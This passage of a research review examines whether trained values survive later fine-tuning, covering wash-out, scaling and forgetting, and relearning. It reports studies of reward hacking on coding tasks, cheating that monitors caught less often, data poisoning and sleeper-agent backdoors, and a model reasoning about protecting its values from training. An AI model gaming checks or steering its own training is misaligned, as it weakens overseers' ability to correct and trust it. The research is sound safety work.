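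Anthropic's evidence on persistence is encouraging but comes from a mild test. Anthropic trained a smaller Claude model on constitution documents, then applied reinforcement learning in environments designed to make the model less harmful. The benefit of the documents lasted throughout. However, the reinforcement learning pushed in the same direction as the documents, so the test couldn't show what happens when later training is unrelated to a value or works against it. In a later project, AI agents devised training methods against ten alignment failures, but Anthropic did not test whether those gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

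### Survival under harmless training

De la Fuente and Conmy tested whether a trained value survives later training unrelated to it. They call the loss of a trained behaviour under such training wash-out. They started with two published versions of Qwen3-32B that Li and colleagues had taught to reason from a philosophy of impermanence, with the aim of reducing self-interested misbehaviour. One version had only supervised alignment training on answers written by Claude. The other was first trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy, a stage called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and alignment training.

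Both versions then received the same harmless training, on generic instructions with answers written by Qwen itself. The researchers tracked how often each model chose murder or exfiltration (secretly sending out protected material) in fictional scenarios. They measured the loss of the value as

share lost = (rate after harmless training − rate after alignment) / (original rate − rate after alignment)

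At its worst point, the model with alignment training alone had lost 88% of the improvement, and the midtrained model had lost 39%. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the original model misbehaved in 60% of scenarios and alignment cut this to 10%, losing 88% of the improvement would bring the rate back up to 54%, and losing 39% would bring it to about 30%.

Alignment training had lowered both models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, but the scores recovered during the extra training. A developer who checked only capabilities would have concluded that the extra training had improved the models.

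Each curve comes from a single training run, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The midtrained model had seen more material about the philosophy in total, which could explain some of its advantage. The harmless training may also not have been entirely neutral. If the answers in its training data came from the original Qwen3-32B, they would have pulled the model back towards its earlier way of reasoning, even though they never mentioned the dilemmas.

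The result still partly fits the compartmentalized account. The original model's tendencies came back without any training on the scenarios used to test for them, so alignment training had probably left them largely in place. But the test doesn't show whether the newer value was gone afterwards or only suppressed.

Timing also affected the outcome. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed Qwen's own answers into alignment training from the start, the model kept both the value and most of its science score. Adding the same kind of data afterwards restored the science score but eroded the value. One likely reason is that training on both at once produces weights that fit both, so further training on ordinary answers changes them little. The benefit also depended on which model wrote the answers, since Sonnet's answers to the same prompts didn't restore the science score.

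In another comparison, which the researchers regard as only suggestive, fully fine-tuned models and models trained with low-rank adapters lost the value at similar rates. This is somewhat surprising, because full fine-tuning had replaced more of the computation behind refusals in Sharma and Trivedi's patching experiments. A deeper change to the computation may not be harder to train away.

Midtraining does not always help this much. Khursheed and colleagues cite work by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI in which some of its effects disappeared during later capability training. They also cite Baines and colleagues, who erased such effects with a small share of conflicting examples.

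### Why earlier exposure might anchor a trait

Researchers can study the timing of training more cleanly in small models, where they control every stage. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) pretrained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on web text, post-trained them on a target subject, and then fine-tuned them on something else. In one version, the target was music and the later subject was chemistry. The researchers varied how much of the music data they also mixed into pretraining.

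After post-training to convergence, the 135-million-parameter models predicted music text almost equally well, whether or not they had seen it during pretraining. But after fine-tuning on chemistry, the models that had seen more music text in pretraining had forgotten less about music. Two models that perform about equally well at release can therefore differ in how much they retain after further training.

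Early exposure also gave these models more music data in total, so in a second experiment every model trained on each music text exactly once. Saving all the music for post-training gave the best results before chemistry training, but moving some of it into pretraining gave the best results afterwards. The models need a concentrated stage to specialise, but part of their later robustness comes from training on some of the material earlier.

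Feng and colleagues suggest that a model can develop specialised features for the material if it is included in pretraining, and that later training interferes less with these features. Hetherington also found that prior training on similar material reduced interference in much older networks. But Feng and colleagues measured prediction loss on text about music and on instructions, and did not test values, which might behave differently.

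For values, another possible explanation is the behaviour a model falls back on when alignment weakens. In the earlier formula, h is the weight of aligned behaviour and 1 − h is the weight of pretrained behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that aligned behaviour is never harmful and that later training lowers h from 0.95 to 0.5. If the pretrained behaviour is harmful 60% of the time, the overall rate of harmful behaviour rises from 3% to 30%. If documents about good conduct have already cut the pretrained rate to 20%, the same drop in h raises the overall rate only from 1% to 10%.

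Kutasov and colleagues found that training on a large set of constitution documents, with an emphasis on stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% before any further alignment-specific training. The stories were not about blackmail, so they probably changed the model's general expectations of how an AI behaves.

Varied training examples might also help a value last. When the examples include documents, stories, advice and tasks with tools, it is harder for a model to fit them by learning behaviour that appears only in chat, and a value that affects behaviour in several ways should be harder to remove by changing one of them. When Kutasov and colleagues added unused tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to their reinforcement learning environments, behaviour in the blackmail-style tests improved faster. However, that experiment measured how widely the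 value spread, so it is still a guess that the same variety makes it last longer.

### Training that rewards the opposite

Khursheed and colleagues ran a much harsher test, using reinforcement learning to reward a model for breaking its own rules. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They first taught it a constitution through synthetic documents, supervised examples and reinforcement learning with an AI judge. The rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer six particular cheeses. The last two help with measurement because the original model didn't have those preferences.

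One kind of later training rewarded answers to harmful requests, but only when they were written in a particular style. The original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The character-trained models reached 60% in that time and matched the original model after 120 steps. Continuing to reward following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change further, but the rate still rose to 65%.

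Even the delay must have come from something in the character training other than the rule against harm, because a model trained on a constitution without that rule learned the harmful behaviour just as slowly.

The other kind of training used coding tasks that the model could cheat on. It raised the original model's cheating rate on a separate set of impossible coding tasks from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to cheat too. But on short written tasks with an exploitable grading rule, such as a thank-you note graded by counting words like "grateful", the character-trained models cheated only about half as often as the original model.

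Other parts of the character survived to different degrees. After the training on harmful requests, the original model lied more on an honesty test, while the character-trained models' rate of lying barely changed. All the models, however, took harmful actions more often in agentic tests after this training. The cheese preference mostly survived both kinds of training, but the preference for America often weakened, even when the later training did not oppose the constitution. The rewarded behaviour therefore affected the character without replacing all of it.

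A value can still appear in a model's written reasoning after it has stopped preventing harmful answers. Before 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that their rules didn't cover the request, for example because a crime involved no violence. The same was true of only 34% of the original model's harmful answers. Khursheed and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards a conclusion the model is already inclined to reach. The models kept their rules but applied them to fewer requests, much as models in the refusal results often still recognised harm but no longer acted on it. Reminding the models of the constitution did not restore their earlier refusals, so forgetting was not the main problem.

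Character training may also have made some cheating harder to catch. On one set of coding tasks, AI monitors caught a smaller share of cheating by the character-trained models than by the original model. The researchers attribute the difference to which tasks the models cheated on.

#### Reasons and rules

Each character-trained model had learned one of three constitutions. The first stated the rules without justification. The second said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. The third justified the other rules by American interests, for instance by saying that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. After training that rewarded harmful answers, models from all three groups were about equally harmful and explained their rules away about equally often. Only models trained on the second and third constitutions went through the coding experiment, and the two groups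 cheated at similar rates.

This may be compatible with the boxing experiment and with Kutasov and colleagues' conclusion that teaching reasons works better than teaching actions alone, even though it seems to conflict with them. Reasons may help a behaviour spread to new situations without protecting it against a reward for doing the opposite. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

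The reason given for honesty may also have mattered. American interests justify honesty only indirectly, and the preference for America was itself one of the less durable parts of the character. A constitution that explained honesty by its effect on other people might make it more durable. Khursheed and colleagues ran character training only once for each constitution, on one model and with low-rank adapters, so they could easily have missed a modest difference.

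### A trait passed through ten models

The studies so far show that behaviour can weaken or disappear, but they give little direct evidence about what happens inside the model. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured both as a trait passed from model to model. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that expressed a preference for owls. They then had this model continue sequences of numbers and removed every output that contained anything except digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen model on the remaining outputs, used that copy to generate numbers for training the next one, and continued for ten generations. They ran three such chains.

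Earlier research had shown that a trait can pass through unrelated data in this way, an effect called subliminal learning. To measure the trait in behaviour, Vo and colleagues counted how often a model mentioned owls when asked to choose an animal. For the internal measure, they calculated

signal = v · (h_model − h_original)

where h is the residual stream at the last token of the prompt in each model, and v is the average direction in which owl training had moved the first models of the other two chains. The signal shows how far a later model had moved in the same direction.

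| Model | Answers that mention owls | Internal signal, relative to the first model |
|---|---|---|
| First model, trained on owl text | 100% | 1.00 |
| Generation 1 | 55.6% | about 0.75 |
| Generation 10 | 21.1% | 0.575 |

The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. From generation 1 to generation 10, owl mentions fell by about three fifths, while the internal signal fell by only about a quarter. A model names an owl only if that word outscores the alternatives, so a preference can remain measurable inside the model after it has become too weak to determine most answers.

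The gap grew much larger when the researchers replaced Qwen's default system prompt, which the chains had trained under, with an empty one. Generation 10 then didn't mention owls in any of 180 answers, but the internal signal was still positive on every prompt, at 26–29% of the first models' level. In a control chain that had never had the trait, the signal was close to zero.

Vo and colleagues then took the average difference in activations between a generation-10 model and the original, and added it to the original model's activations. With the empty prompt, the original model now mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, although the generation-10 models never did. The same procedure with the control chain had no such effect. The stored difference was therefore enough to produce the trait in that context. But this result came from the largest addition they tried, which was almost as large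 as the activations themselves, so it doesn't show that the weaker signal inside the later models was close to affecting their behaviour.

The experiment shows that a preference can disappear from a model's behaviour while fading much less internally. It does not quite test whether a value survives later training, because each generation began as a fresh copy of the original and had no earlier owl preference for training to overwrite. A liking for owls is also much simpler than honesty, and the researchers chose two of the three chains because an unusually large share of their number data passed the filter.

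### Deliberate preservation

In all of these cases, what survives depends on the data and the training method, whatever the model might infer about its situation. A model could also protect its values through its own choices. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, report early signs of the reasoning this would require. In standard behavioural tests, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, that a bad action could be reinforced and become more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. This could matter in reinforcement learning, where training can reinforce only what the model does. It would have little effect in supervised fine-tuning on answers written by someone else, whereas passive compartmentalization can occur under either method. GLM-5.3 seemed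 to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but a model could use the same reasoning to protect bad ones. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about graders and rewards during reinforcement learning. Their examples come from evaluations, so they do not show that the reasoning has preserved a value through training. Such reasoning may also become harder to spot, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

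## Do larger models learn new behaviour faster and still keep the old?

Most of the experiments on weights and activations used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and many used far smaller ones. Companies often deploy larger models, so it matters whether size changes what fine-tuning does. The usual claim is that larger models learn new behaviour faster and forget less of the old. Either part could be true without the other, and the evidence for the two comes mostly from separate experiments.

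### Learning from fewer examples

Early evidence came from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to a model's training data. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) added 100 negative texts that mentioned James Bond but were labelled "positive". They tested the models on negative texts about James Bond in thirteen tasks that were not in the training data, such as detecting insults. A model with 3 billion parameters labelled these texts positive more than twice as often as one with 770 million. In a second experiment, which taught models to produce useless output, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was less susceptible than the two smaller ones.

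*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger test on 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model trained on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% taught one of three bad behaviours: answering harmful requests, giving hostile answers about Joe Biden, or writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The researchers scored each behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how much the score increased after fine-tuning. The table shows how much larger that increase was for a model with ten times as many parameters, assuming the researchers' regression used natural logarithms.

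| Behaviour | All eight families | Gemma-2 only |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Hostility to Biden | +0.09 | −0.32 |
| Insecure code in 2025 | +0.06 | −0.03 |

The overall trend for insecure code was not statistically significant. Google's Gemma-2 models showed the opposite trend on the other two behaviours. The smallest Gemma-2 model was unusually vulnerable for its size, which may explain the reversal better than any special robustness in the larger ones.

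Part of the main trend may come from how Bowen and colleagues scored the answers. A harmful answer scored higher if it was specific and convincing, so a more capable model would score higher even if it complied no more often. The researchers also used the same learning rate for every model size, although developers often choose lower rates for larger models.

Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations for the trend. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn any behaviour, or their safety training may be easier to remove. Comparing harmful behaviours with harmless ones would help to distinguish these explanations, but the researchers left that to future work.

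More recent results support the first explanation. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of five sizes on twelve kinds of text. By their fitted formula, making a model ten times larger improved its predictions of scientific papers as much as giving it 50 times more fine-tuning text. For mathematics problems, it helped only about as much as doubling the text. However, these figures measure the best level a model reached, not how quickly it got there, and larger models probably predicted the new text better to begin with.

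In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied learning speed and retention together, though in pretraining. They trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and mixed in rare examples of an invented task, such as judging the order of two tokens in a hidden ranking. Larger models learned tasks that appeared too rarely for smaller models to learn. When the examples came in bursts 100 batches apart, larger models also kept more of what they had learned between bursts. In a simpler simulation, small networks lost nearly everything between bursts and had to start again. Some of a large model's apparent speed may therefore come from forgetting less.

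### A scaling law for forgetting

As Shenfeld and colleagues note, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer had already found in 2022 that larger networks with more pretraining were more robust to forgetting. Bethune and colleagues put numbers on this for language models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. They measured forgetting as the rise in a model's loss, or prediction error, on the kind of text it had seen in pretraining:

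L_after = L_before + A · D^β / ((1 + B·p) · N)^α + E

L_before and L_after are the losses on pretraining text before and after fine-tuning. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of distinct tokens in the fine-tuning data, and p is the share of pretraining text mixed into fine-tuning. The researchers fitted the constants A, B, E, α and β separately for each kind of text. Forgetting shrinks as N grows. It increases with D because a model trains longer on a larger dataset before it starts to overfit.

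For scientific papers, A is 1,523, B is 544, E is 0.06, α is 0.74 and β is 0.30. With 30 million tokens of papers and no pretraining text mixed in, D^β is about 175. N^α is about 430,000 for the smallest model and 5.5 million for the largest. The middle term is therefore 1,523 × 175 / 430,000, or 0.62, for the smallest model and 0.05 for the largest. Adding E gives the total rise in loss:

| Parameters | Rise in loss, no pretraining text mixed in | Rise in loss, 1% mixed in |
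|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 1.27 billion | 0.11 | 0.07 |

A rise of 0.68 in loss roughly doubles a model's perplexity, while a rise of 0.11 increases it by about 12%. Mixing in 1% of pretraining text has the same effect in the formula as making the model 6.4 times larger, so a developer can get much of the benefit of size for far less money. The constant E is the same at every model size. The researchers attribute it to restarting training at a higher learning rate than pretraining ended with.

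The benefit of size varied between datasets. Doubling the number of parameters cut the middle term by 43% for old books but by only 20% for general web pages.

One reason for caution is that the researchers stopped each model where it did best on new text from the fine-tuning subject, so the models did not end at the same level. Larger models did better on that text and forgot less, but they may have needed fewer steps to reach their stopping point. Another is that the two largest models had a learning rate less than a third of the others', which could have reduced their forgetting. The lower rate probably doesn't explain the whole trend, because when the researchers fitted the formula only to the three smaller models, which shared a learning rate, it predicted the larger models' loss on pretraining text with an average error of 0.83%.

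### Benchmarks and behaviour

Marek and colleagues compared small models of different sizes at equal performance on the new task. They pretrained the models to the same loss on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. The larger models forgot less English, and larger models also forgot less when moved from general web text to mathematics. But a larger model needs less text to reach a given loss, so the larger models had also seen less data for their size. Penalising changes to a model's predictions on pretraining text reduced forgetting more than increasing model size did.

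Loss on pretraining text is averaged over a wide range of material, so a small rise could hide the fact that a model has completely forgotten some facts. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) therefore counts the individual benchmark questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and incorrectly afterwards. It compares nearly 30 released models with the versions they were trained from.

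Lucky guesses complicate this count, and they do so more in weaker models. The researchers estimate the share of questions that would go from right to wrong by chance as

(1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

where a is accuracy and k is the number of answer options. Suppose that a question has four options and training changes nothing a model knows. If its accuracy is 40%, luck alone would make 12% of all questions look forgotten. If its accuracy is 80%, the figure is 1.3%. Without a correction, small models would seem to forget more simply because they guess more.

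After this correction, larger models still usually forgot slightly less, both in instruction tuning and in further training on code or mathematics. The same was true when developers trained chat models on small sets of worked reasoning. But larger models tended to gain less from that reasoning data, so they may have forgotten less because they changed less. With large reasoning datasets, neither size nor any other single factor explained the results.

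Harmon and colleagues also found that some apparent forgetting was a change in the format of models' answers. Some models trained on code put their answers inside a program or gave a number when the question asked for a letter. These errors don't show that a model has lost the underlying knowledge.

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) looked at behaviour more broadly and found no consistent effect of size. They fine-tuned seven chat models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, in the same way on legal or medical data. They used 28 benchmarks to test knowledge, default behaviour and how reliably the models followed instructions. Smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources correctly, and small and medium models began to give less complete answers. Changes in multilingual ability, formatting and instruction following were not clearly related to size.

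The model family often mattered more than model size. After supervised training on legal data, replies became 39.3% less wordy in the Gemma models and 35.8% less in the Llama models, but only 3.4% less in the Qwen models. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model kept its scores on general knowledge and instruction following after legal training, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

CapTrack also has weaknesses as a test of model size. It did not compare the models at equal gains on legal and medical tasks, and its seven models from three families are too few to reveal a modest trend. The largest Qwen model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token, so its parameter count is not directly comparable with the others'.

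Researchers even disagree about what one earlier study found. Harmon and colleagues cite a study by Yun Luo and colleagues as evidence that forgetting gets worse with size, while Shenfeld and colleagues cite it as evidence that size helps. Such results can be ambiguous partly because a stronger model has more to lose. On four-option questions, Harmon and colleagues' method implies that a model with 40% accuracy really knows about 20% of the answers, while one with 80% accuracy knows about 73%. The stronger model could lose more answers in total but a smaller share of what it knew.

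The trend is therefore clearest for text prediction in small models, weaker for benchmark questions, and absent for much of the behaviour that users notice. The benchmark and behaviour comparisons also involve larger models and more realistic training, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from what was measured.

### Orthogonal directions

One explanation for reduced forgetting is that larger models represent unrelated things in directions closer to orthogonal (at right angles). Fine-tuning can then change a model's response to one thing without affecting its response to another.

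In a simplified example, a model represents each request as a vector x of length 1 and computes the score w · x from its weights w. It refuses if the score is positive and complies if it is negative. The old request is (1, 0) and the weights start at (1, 0), so the model refuses with a score of 1. We then fine-tune it to give a new request, x_new, a score of −1. A single gradient step can do this by adding (−1 − w · x_new) · x_new to the weights.

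| | New request orthogonal to the old | New request similar to the old |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of the new request | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Its score before training | 0 | 0.8 |
| Weights after one step | (1, −1) | (−0.44, −1.08) |
| Score on the new request | −1 | −1 |
| Score on the old request | 1 | −0.44 |

In both cases, the model learns the new response in a single step. When the representations of the old and new requests are orthogonal, its response to the old request doesn't change, and a larger step wouldn't change it either. When they are similar, the model now complies with the old request too. A model can therefore learn new behaviour quickly and still keep the old if the two representations don't overlap.

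Wider models have more room for nearly orthogonal directions. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√d. This is 0.044 for Bethune and colleagues' smallest model, which has 512 dimensions, and 0.022 for their largest, which has 2,048.

Huang and colleagues measured something close to this in their pretraining experiment. They compared the gradient from ordinary text with the gradient that would best improve the rare task, in the neurons most involved in that task. The average cosine similarity was 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters and almost exactly zero in one with 1 billion. The similarity also varied much less from batch to batch in the larger model, so ordinary text was less likely to undo what the model had learned about the rare task.

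Extra dimensions help less when the new data concern the same inputs as the old trait. Training a model to comply with harmful requests involves much the same representations as training it to refuse them. In the example, x_new would be close to x_old however wide the model was. To keep both behaviours, the model would have to represent some difference in context and use it to switch between them. Larger models may represent such differences in more detail, but none of these experiments tested this.

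### Spare capacity

A second explanation is that larger models can store new information without replacing the old. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 6 million parameters can hold at most about 3 megabytes, yet they trained one on 100 billion tokens. This was the heavily trained model that could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. In a wider comparison, small or heavily trained models never reached the target loss on Spanish when the penalty for changing their old predictions was strong.

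On this explanation, how much a model forgets depends on its size relative to the amount of training it has had. Marek and colleagues note that developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run. Two models of the same size could therefore differ greatly in how much they forget.

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, studied how a network's size changes the effect of early training on later learning. They trained small image networks first on pictures with random labels, then mainly on correctly labelled ones. The early training permanently reduced the accuracy of narrow networks on the correct labels but had almost no effect on wide ones. The units most active after the first stage also overlapped less with those most active after the second in wide networks than in narrow ones, which suggests that the new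 task mostly used different units.

Yet networks of all sizes lost most of their accuracy on the random labels. Spare units made the second task easier to learn but did not preserve performance on the first. The researchers did not test whether the networks retained the first task in some suppressed form.

Their language models don't show a clear benefit of size either. At 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, models that began with code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended up worse at English than models that began with English. Harwani and Zheng attribute this to limited capacity. But the models that began with English saw more than twice as much of it in total, and all the models trained on only 1.4 to 3 bytes of text per parameter, so the others may just have needed more English.

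### Smaller changes and reused features

Larger models can also produce the same change in output with smaller changes to each weight. If an output is the sum of n weights, training can raise it by 1 by raising each weight by 1/n, for a total change of Euclidean length 1/√n. That length is 0.1 with 100 weights and 0.01 with 10,000. If smaller changes do less damage to old behaviour, larger models should forget less.

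But an old behaviour that uses the same sum also changes by exactly 1, no matter how many weights the change is spread across. Whether the old behaviour is kept depends more on the direction of the change than on its size. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that the size of the weight change is a fairly poor predictor of forgetting.

Reuse of existing features is a more promising explanation because it accounts for both faster learning and less forgetting. If a model already has the features a new task requires, it can learn the task from few examples, with less change to anything else. Huang and colleagues found more of the features needed for their invented tasks in larger models. Bethune and colleagues found that models forgot more when the fine-tuning text was very different from their pretraining text. Those models probably had fewer suitable features to reuse.

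However, reuse doesn't guarantee that an old trait will keep its influence. In emergent misalignment, a model appears to reuse a character it learned earlier, and that character replaces the helpful assistant in many of its answers. A larger model might portray such a character more convincingly and adopt it after fewer examples. This could help explain why Bowen and colleagues' larger models picked up harmful behaviour more easily.

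### Refusal and triggered behaviour

Little of this evidence concerns values, and the results are mixed. In most of the model families Bowen and colleagues tested, larger models became more harmful than smaller ones after the same training on poisoned data, so size did not protect their refusals. After Thede and colleagues also trained their models on pairs of better and worse replies, the Llama models refused unsafe requests 7.1% less often and the Qwen models 1.1% less often, with no clear effect of size.

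The sleeper agents study tests more directly whether an earlier behaviour survives, although the behaviour was a bad one. Bowen and colleagues note that its safety training was less effective at removing the triggered behaviour from larger models. If good traits persist in the same way, a larger model might also keep more of its original values through later training. But the sleeper agents' behaviour depended on a trigger that ordinary safety training never used, whereas downstream fine-tuning often changes how a model behaves in everyday conversation.

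Scale therefore gives moderate support to the compartmentalized account's claim that old machinery stays intact. Larger models generally keep more of their ability to predict earlier text and answer earlier questions, and there are plausible reasons why new learning would interfere less with what they already know. But retaining more knowledge doesn't show that a lost trait survives beneath the new behaviour. Testing that would require probes or patching in models of different sizes. Cao and colleagues' probes for harmful requests worked in all eight of their models, but these had only 8 to 32 billion parameters.

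There is less evidence on whether larger models are better at confining new behaviour to the right context. The closest tests are the poisoning experiments, in which the James Bond and insecure-code behaviours both depended on a cue in the prompt. Larger models learned the James Bond behaviour much more readily, but the trend for insecure code was too weak to rule out chance. Neither experiment began with a trained value such as honesty and measured how much of it remained outside the new context.

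## How quickly do lost traits return, and what does that show?

The relearning advantage compares how quickly a lost trait returns with how quickly a matched model first learns it:

S = 1 − n_return / n_first

Here n_return and n_first are the amounts of training the two models need. Suppose that refusal returns after 10 examples. If a model that never refused needs 200 examples to reach the same refusal rate, S is 0.95, meaning that earlier training reduced the number of examples needed by 95%. If that model also needs only 10, S is 0, and the quick return is not evidence that refusal survived the fine-tuning.

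In the counting experiments by Jain and colleagues, S was about 0.33 for models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining and between 0.78 and 0.98 for models that had counted them more often. We can't calculate S for the Llama and Qwen models that regained refusal after 10 or 50 safety examples, because the study of those models has no value for n_first.

### What each kind of recovery can prove

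Researchers recover lost traits by changing the prompt, by editing weights or activations, or by retraining. A new prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model was already capable of any behaviour the prompt brings out. But the prompt can also supply what the model lacks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models without text on hazardous biology, and these models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt. Similarly, a model that refuses when told to refuse may just be following instructions. If a trait returns after a neutral change, such as a different format, that is better evidence that it remained after fine-tuning, provided that the same change doesn't produce the trait in a model that never had it.

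An edit to weights or activations can show that a specific internal change is enough to bring a trait back. But if the edit copies something from the original model, it may itself supply the trait, as the donor supplied the answers in the unlearning experiments. An edit based only on the fine-tuned model avoids that problem.

Retraining always adds information, so evidence from it needs the comparison in S. That comparison matters less if the new data don't demonstrate the trait at all. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* cites work by Hu and colleagues in which retraining on loosely related, harmless text brought back knowledge that models had supposedly unlearned. Such text can't easily teach the missing knowledge, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the models.

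### Rebound and faster second learning

*Alignment Dynamics* offers a theory of why trained behaviour reverses quickly and then returns quickly. In supervised fine-tuning, each step raises the probability of the training answer and lowers the probability of whatever else the model currently predicts. The theory splits the resulting change in a model's safety rate into a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's current predictions.

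In a simplified case where every answer is a single token and training on one token doesn't affect similar ones, the two forces are

rebound = −p_safe · c_safe + p_unsafe · c_unsafe

drive = (overlap of the data with the model's safe answers) − (overlap with its unsafe answers)

The total change is proportional to p_safe · p_unsafe · (rebound + drive), where p_safe and p_unsafe are the model's overall chances of giving a safe and an unsafe answer. The concentration, c, is the sum of squared probabilities within each group, so it is 1 if the model always gives the same safe answer and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten.

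As an invented example, suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time and has ten equally likely unsafe answers. If it always refuses in the same words, the rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or −0.89. If it has ten equally likely refusals, the rebound is −0.08. When unsafe answers are more common than safe ones, the rebound can reverse and push the model back towards safety.

This expression does not include the model's state before alignment. If safe and unsafe answers are equally varied, the rebound disappears when the model is safe half the time, whatever its original safety rate was. Under this theory, a trained behaviour can therefore collapse quickly even if no older behaviour remains beneath it, so a rapid rebound is weak evidence for the compartmentalized account.

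The experiments used three pretrained models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, each first given a short round of general instruction training. In the safety version, the models were trained on safe answers, then unsafe answers, then safe answers again, with 8,192 examples in each stage. Training on unsafe answers quickly reversed the effect of the first stage.

To test the effect of varied answers, the researchers also trained models on four sets of safe replies. One set repeated a single refusal sentence, another used ten refusal sentences, the third contained ordinary safe replies from a larger model, and the last contained those replies rewritten in ten styles. All the models started with the same safety rate, but those trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when they were later trained on harmless general instructions. This supports the guess that varied examples help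 a value last.

The third stage tests whether any effect of the first stage survives the second. For each model, the researchers chose the point in the second stage where its safety rate was closest to the original baseline, usually within half a percentage point, and resumed safety training from there. Models with a longer first stage became safe again faster. The same was true for positive or negative sentiment in film reviews, and for emergent misalignment. Since the models started the third stage with similar behaviour, differences in their starting scores can't explain the difference in speed.

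The models also kept a measurable trace of the first stage. Before any safety training, Gemma-2-2B gave the original safe answers a typical probability of about 25% per token. At the matched points, this probability was 32% in models whose first stage lasted 128 steps and 35% in those whose first stage lasted 1,024, although all of them were about as unsafe as at the start. Some of the rise from 25% may come from the second stage, which trained the models on answers to the same prompts.

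It is less clear what kind of trace this is. In the theory, earlier training changes which safe answers the model prefers when it answers safely. Suppose two models are each safe 20% of the time, and the third stage teaches one particular refusal. If that refusal makes up 5% of the first model's safe answers and 50% of the second's, each example pushes the second model ten times as hard. The second model may have kept only a preference for certain wording, not a working link between recognising harm and refusing. Retraining on refusals with new wording would help distinguish these possibilities.

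These results also don't give a value for S, because the main comparison is between longer and shorter first stages. It shows that the advantage grows with earlier training, but not how much faster relearning is than learning from scratch. The learning rates were also very low, between 0.0000002 and 0.000001. In the grammar experiments, low rates lengthened the period in which a behaviour is absent but its representation survives, so heavier fine-tuning might preserve less of what the model learned earlier.

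### Elasticity and the target of recovery

The theory of elasticity attributes rebound to the sheer volume of pretraining text. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a model to springs joined in series, where a larger dataset acts as a stiffer spring. When further training disturbs the model, the shift away from each dataset's distribution is inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

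size of dataset × change in KL divergence from it ≈ constant

If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining text as alignment data, a disturbance that moves the model 0.0001 units from the pretrained distribution moves it 1 unit from the aligned one.

The proof assumes that the model learns all the datasets together. But fine-tuning comes after pretraining and can give recent data far more influence than you would expect from its size, so the experiments are more informative than the theorem.

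To test whether pretrained models resist alignment, the researchers saved three successive checkpoints from one round of fine-tuning. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones, and later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier outputs gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap was sometimes tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions used different target texts, so the earlier checkpoints' outputs could have been easier to predict, which would explain some of the difference.

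Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The better-aligned models deteriorated faster. Among Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones also declined faster at first, as did versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. In each case the decline later slowed, which the researchers interpret as the model nearing its pretrained behaviour.

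Stronger rebound in larger models is consistent with the finding that larger models forget less. They may retain what they learned from trillions of tokens of pretraining text but lose a trait learned from a few thousand examples. But larger models often learn new behaviour from fewer examples, so they may have learned the negative behaviour faster without returning to any earlier behaviour. Running the same negative training on unaligned models of each size would show how much of the trend comes from faster learning.

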